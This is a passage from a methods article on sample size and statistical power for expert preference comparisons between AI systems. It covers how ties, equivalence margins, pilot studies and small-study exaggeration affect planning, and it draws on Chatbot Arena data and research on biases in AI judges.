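Ties still have to be collected but don't count towards $n$, so the total number of comparisons needed is $n/(1-t)$. If A's observed shares were the true ones, $\delta$ would be 0.133, and the team would need about 148 decided comparisons, or about 246 including ties.

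| True decided win rate | Decided comparisons | Total with 20% ties | Total with 40% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,051 | 1,313 | 1,751 |
| 60% | 263 | 328 | 438 |
| 63.3% (A) | 148 | 185 | 246 |
| 65% | 117 | 146 | 195 |
| 70% | 66 | 82 | 109 |
| 80% | 29 | 36 | 49 |

Detecting a preference half as large takes four times as many comparisons. Accepting 80% power instead of 90% cuts the number needed by about a quarter, to 184 for A.

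Matsouaka and Coles give a slightly more accurate formula in terms of the win margin $D$:

$$N=\left[\frac{1.96\sqrt{1-t}+1.28\sqrt{1-t-D^2}}{D}\right]^2.$$

It allows for the fact that the standard error is a little smaller when the systems really differ, and gives 243 for A.

Published sample size calculations often leave out ties. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied whether AI judges favour answers from their own model. They calculated that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power would take about 114 observations, close to the 117 in the table. That figure was right for their study because the judges had to rank answers without ties, but a team whose experts tie 40% of the time would need 195 observations. Hoover (2005), in *Extending Power and Sample Size Approaches Developed for McNemar's Procedure*, found that textbooks and software for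 the sign test covered only wins and losses, and showed how to extend methods for McNemar's test to include ties.

With 100 comparisons, the invented study would detect A's advantage only about 54% of the time. That sample size is typical. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation and warns that most such studies are too small to detect small differences between models.

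The figure of 54% is useful for planning the next study, but it adds no information about the study that produced the 38 wins and 22 losses. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns against calculating a finished study's power from its own result. Any result close to the 5% threshold gives a power of about 50%, so the calculation only restates the p-value.

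Simulation is recommended for designs with no simple formula. The analyst assumes a true difference, generates thousands of artificial data sets, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction. The same method works when experts rate several prompts each, as long as the artificial data reproduce the similarity among each expert's ratings.

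### Showing equivalence

Equivalence usually takes more data than preference. Suppose the equivalence margin is ±10 points, experts tie 40% of the time, and the true win margin is zero. With two one-sided tests at the 5% level, the observed margin must stay at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. For 90% power, the range of acceptable results must cover the middle 90% of the bell curve, which extends another 1.645 standard errors on each side of zero. The 10 points must therefore equal 3.29 standard errors:

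$$0.10=3.29\sqrt{\frac{0.60}{N}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=\frac{3.29^2\times0.60}{0.10^2}\approx 650.$$

| Equivalence margin | No ties | 20% ties | 40% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 481 | 385 | 289 |
| ±10 points | 1,082 | 866 | 649 |
| ±5 points | 4,329 | 3,463 | 2,597 |

Each comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average, so 650 comparisons at that rate would take more than 650 hours of expert time. If 40% of comparisons are ties, fewer than about 163 comparisons could not establish equivalence within 10 points, even if wins and losses were exactly equal.

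The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes the two systems are exactly equal, which is rarely true of different systems. A study of 650 has about 74% power if one system really leads by 3 points and only 50% if it leads by 5, although both leads are well inside the margin.

Showing only that a new system is less than 10 points worse than the old one takes about 514 comparisons if the two are equally good. If the new system is actually 5 points better, about 230 are enough.

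### When the tie rate is different from the guess

Suppose a team wants to detect a decided win rate of 63.3%, expects 20% ties and collects 185 comparisons. Its power depends on how many experts actually call a tie:

| True tie rate | Decided comparisons expected | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 185 | 96% |
| 20% | 148 | 91% |
| 40% | 111 | 81% |
| 60% | 74 | 63% |

A tie rate above the team's guess lowers power more than a rate equally far below it raises power. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0% or 40%, the team's guess of 20% is right on average, but the average power is 88% instead of 91%.

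Nietert and Dooley (2011), in *The power of the sign test given uncertainty*, measured how uncertainty about the tie rate affects the power of clinical trials. They calculated the average power over a range of possible tie rates instead of assuming one fixed rate. The average power fell below 80% in 46 of 64 scenarios and below 70% in 10 of them. They conclude that trials which ignore this uncertainty will tend to be underpowered.

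This problem arises when the team states its goal as a decided win rate. If the goal is a win margin, overestimating the tie rate is the dangerous mistake. A team that wants to detect a margin of 16 points and expects 40% ties will collect 243 comparisons. If nobody calls a tie, the test's power is only 71%, because scores of +1 and −1 vary more than scores that include many zeros. Which case applies depends on where the ties come from, since ties on easy prompts leave the decided win rate unchanged, while ties from undecided experts who would otherwise guess leave the margin unchanged.

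The simplest protection is to set the number of decided comparisons in advance and collect until the study reaches it. To detect A's advantage, the team would stop at 148 wins and losses combined, regardless of the number of ties. The sign test remains valid because the stopping point doesn't depend on which system is ahead. The team can't know the total number of comparisons in advance, but with 40% ties it would usually need between 220 and 270.

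A team can also check the tie rate partway through without revealing who is winning. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* describes such a design for two medical tests given to the same patients. The researchers begin with the smallest sample that could be enough, count how often the tests disagree, and recalculate the sample size. In a preference study, the share of decided comparisons can't be smaller than the win margin. A team looking for a 16-point margin would therefore start with 62 comparisons, the number needed if 84% were ties, and extend the study to 243 if only 40% were ties.

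### How close are real systems?

All of these calculations need a plausible size for the difference, which Lee looked for in four public collections of human preferences. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench compare chatbots. Users write their own prompts in Chatbot Arena, while MT-Bench has a fixed set of questions. Pick-a-Pic contains choices between AI-generated images, and BigCodeArena between AI-written programs that users can run.

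Lee calls a comparison a "near-tie" if its decided win rate is within 10 percentage points of 50%. A near-tie is a roughly even record over many judgments, not a single judgment of "about equal".

| Data | Comparisons studied | Near-ties | Median distance from 50% among near-ties | Decided judgments needed at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 model pairs | 6 (17.6%) | 7.2 points | About 510 |
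| MT-Bench | 15 model pairs | 3 (20%) | 3.7 points | About 1,900 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 combinations of a prompt and a model pair | 710 (14.2%) | 4.5 points | About 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 model pairs | 27 (41%) | 4.9 points | About 1,100 |

The last column uses the formula $2.63/\delta^2$. For Pick-a-Pic and BigCodeArena, Lee's appendix reports about 1,600 and 1,364 judgments, roughly a quarter more than the paper's formula gives.

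Half of the Arena pairs had a decided win rate at least 32 points from 50%, so these data don't support the abstract's claim that most comparisons have small margins. About 26 decided judgments would be enough to detect a 32-point distance. At the 25th percentile the distance was 19 points, which takes 73 judgments to detect, and at the 10th percentile it was 8.2 points, which takes 395. Lee attributes the large typical distance to selection, since the Arena sample includes only pairs with at least 200 decided judgments, and pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect a smaller difference than the Arena median.

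The estimates for the closest pairs are uncertain because there are few such pairs. Lee's 95% interval for the 10th percentile in Arena runs from 5.7 to 18.6 points. A gap at the low end would require about 810 judgments, and one at the high end about 76. In Pick-a-Pic and BigCodeArena, some comparisons had only ten decided judgments, so chance affects which ones look close. With ten decided judgments, the observed win rate between two equally preferred systems would be more than 10 points from 50% about a third of the time.

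There is better evidence that close pairs in Arena really are close. Lee took pairs that eventually had over 200 judgments and estimated the difference from the first 50. The early and final estimates had a rank correlation of 0.93, and every pair that looked close after 50 judgments was still close at the end.

Lee also suggests that teams with small budgets use curated prompts, because win rates for the same model pairs varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Arena as in MT-Bench. Lee reports larger margins on MT-Bench, but the paper's table shows slightly smaller ones at the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles. Curated prompts may still help a team that chooses them to expose a particular difference, but the result then applies to those prompts and not to everyday use.

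### Is leaving out ties the best case?

Lee discards ties and calls the resulting sample sizes a best case. This is essentially correct for testing which option evaluators prefer, because the alternatives are no more powerful. Hemelrijk proved that splitting ties equally has less power than discarding them, and the trinomial test of Bian and colleagues has no more power in large samples.

The sample sizes are also a best case because they count only decided judgments, and a team will have to collect ties as well. Ties were most common in close pairs, which already need the most judgments. Across Arena pairs with at least 200 decided judgments, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% among those with win rates near 50%. The correlation between a pair's tie rate and its distance from 50% was −0.575. The 510 decided judgments for a typical close Arena pair therefore become about 640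 judgments in total.

To see how much the treatment of ties matters, Lee recalculated the 10th-percentile distance in three ways:

| Treatment of ties | Distance from 50% | Judgments, by the formula | Judgments, as Lee reports them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 13.3 points | 149 | 186 |
| Half a win for each model | 10.5 points | 238 | 300 |
| Count them against one model | 9.3 points | 304 | 385 |

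The distance of 13.3 points doesn't match the 8.2 points the paper gives elsewhere for the same percentile, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the numbers themselves. Lee concludes that other treatments of ties only increase the number of judgments required.

Much of the increase in the second row comes from using $2.63/\delta^2$, a binomial formula that overstates the standard error of a half-credit rate. A fall from 13.3 to 10.5 points implies a tie rate of about 21%. With the correct standard error, the team would need 149/0.79, or about 188 judgments in total, of which 149 would be decided. Leaving out the ties and then collecting enough extra judgments to make up for them gives the same total.

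Counting ties as losses for one model changes what the win rate measures rather than how precise it is. In the invented study, it would turn A's 38 wins, 40 ties and 22 losses into 38 wins and 62 losses, and B would appear to be preferred.

Leaving out ties is not the best case for an equivalence claim about the win margin, which needs fewer comparisons when ties are common.

### Why small studies exaggerate

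In a small study, only a large observed lead is statistically significant. If the true lead is modest, the small studies that find a significant difference are mostly those in which chance made the lead look bigger than it is.

Card and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 65% of people prefer system B. A study of 100 people detects the preference over 80% of the time, and a study of 25 people about 30% of the time. With 25 people and an exact test, at least 18 (72%) must choose B for a significant result in its favour, so every such result overstates the true 65%. B's win rate averages 76% in those results.

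The same thing happens when there are ties. If the true probabilities are 38% wins, 40% ties and 22% losses, the true margin is 16 points, but the significant results are higher on average:

| Comparisons | Power | Average margin when the result is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 35 points |
| 50 | 30% | 28 points |
| 100 | 54% | 22 points |
| 246 | 90% | 17 points |

A reader who hears only about the successful studies of 30 comparisons would think A's lead was more than twice its real size.

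The problem is much worse when a study has almost no chance of detecting the true difference. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a calculation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin for a study with 6% power. Statistically significant results from such a study would overstate the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would point in the wrong direction.

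Selecting significant results causes the exaggeration, so a team can avoid adding to it by publishing its estimate and interval whatever the p-value. It can also use a Bayesian prior that pulls large estimates towards zero. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) explains that this partly corrects the bias if the prior fits earlier experiments well, but a poor prior can leave the bias in place or make it worse. For example, 14 wins, 12 ties and 4 losses give a lead of 33 points. A prior worth 20 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses reduces the estimate to 11 points, which is too low if the true lead is 16.

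### The trouble with planning from a pilot

Many teams run a small pilot and use its result to plan the main study. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decided judgments. In the paper's example, one model wins 56% of 50 decided judgments, so $\delta$ is 0.06 and the main study needs about 731 decided judgments.

A pilot with 28 wins out of 50 barely narrows the number of comparisons needed, because the 95% Wilson interval for the win rate runs from 42.3% to 68.8%. If the true rate is 68.8%, 74 decided judgments are enough to detect the preference, but if it is 50%, there is no preference to detect at any sample size.

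The errors don't cancel out, because teams tend to go ahead after encouraging pilots. Suppose the true decided win rate is 60%, which takes 263 decided comparisons to detect with 90% power. A team runs a pilot of 50 decided comparisons and continues only if the formula gives a sample size of 500 or fewer. About a third of such teams will stop. The others will run studies with an average power of about 69% instead of 90%, because many of their pilots overstated the preference. For example, a pilot with a decided win rate of 70% would lead to a study of 66 decided comparisons, which has a power of 37%.

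*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* describes the same sequence in medicine. A small trial suggests that a drug reduces the rate of bad outcomes by 35%, and researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm it. If the true reduction is only 8%, the first estimate was inflated and the second trial will probably find nothing. People will say that the first result failed to replicate, even though the second trial was too small to reliably detect the true reduction.

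It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a company would switch systems only for a win margin of at least 15 points, it should plan to detect a 15-point margin, regardless of the pilot result. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of possible differences, using earlier studies where they exist.

Pilots are more useful for estimating the tie rate. If 20 of 50 pilot comparisons are ties, the 95% interval for the tie rate is 27.6% to 53.8%. For a decided win rate of 63.3%, the total needed would be between 204 and 320 comparisons, a range narrow enough to plan around. A pilot can also reveal confusing instructions or prompts that every system answers equally well.

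### What 30 or 50 ratings can still establish

With 40% ties and 80% power, 50 comparisons can detect a large preference, with a win margin of about 30 points (for example, 45% wins and 15% losses). With 30 comparisons, the margin has to be about 38 points. Fagerland and colleagues found similar numbers for McNemar's test. Detecting a 35-point difference took an average of 24 pairs with the mid-p test and 27 with the exact test. They averaged over many scenarios and warn against using these figures to plan a particular study.

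If 20 of the 50 comparisons (40%) are ties, the winner needs at least 21 of the 30 decided ones for a significant result. With 30 comparisons and the same share of ties, it needs at least 14 of 18. Some systems do have leads this large. The AI audiologist won 107 comparisons and lost 5, and a much smaller study would have detected its lead.

A small study can also rule out a very large difference. After 15 wins, 20 ties and 15 losses, the 95% Bonett–Price interval is about ±21 points. A team that feared a new system might trail by 30 points can rule that out, but it can't conclude that the systems are equivalent within 10 points.

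Experts can find common faults in a few dozen outputs, even when their preferences are inconclusive. If 5% of a system's answers contain a dangerous error that experts would recognise, they have a 79% chance of seeing at least one in 30 answers and a 92% chance in 50. If they find none in 50 answers, the team can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5.8%. That limit may be too high for medical advice, but it is more useful than an inconclusive win rate.

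Adding cheap AI ratings can reduce the number of expert ratings needed. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having an AI judge rate every item and experts rate only some of them, with more expert ratings for the kinds of items on which the AI predicts expert ratings poorly. The analyst then uses the relationship between the two sets of ratings to improve the estimate. In a simple version, with a random sample of expert ratings and a very large number of AI ratings, the number of expert ratings needed is multiplied by $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between AI and expert scores. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce A's 246 comparisons to about 185, and a correlation of 0.2 would save only about ten.

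Expert ratings are still needed because AI judges have biases of their own. Ansari and colleagues had eight models rank one another's answers to the 620 questions from the physician evaluation of OpenEvidence. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. A team that added AI votes to its 50 expert ratings would get a narrower interval around a possibly biased result.
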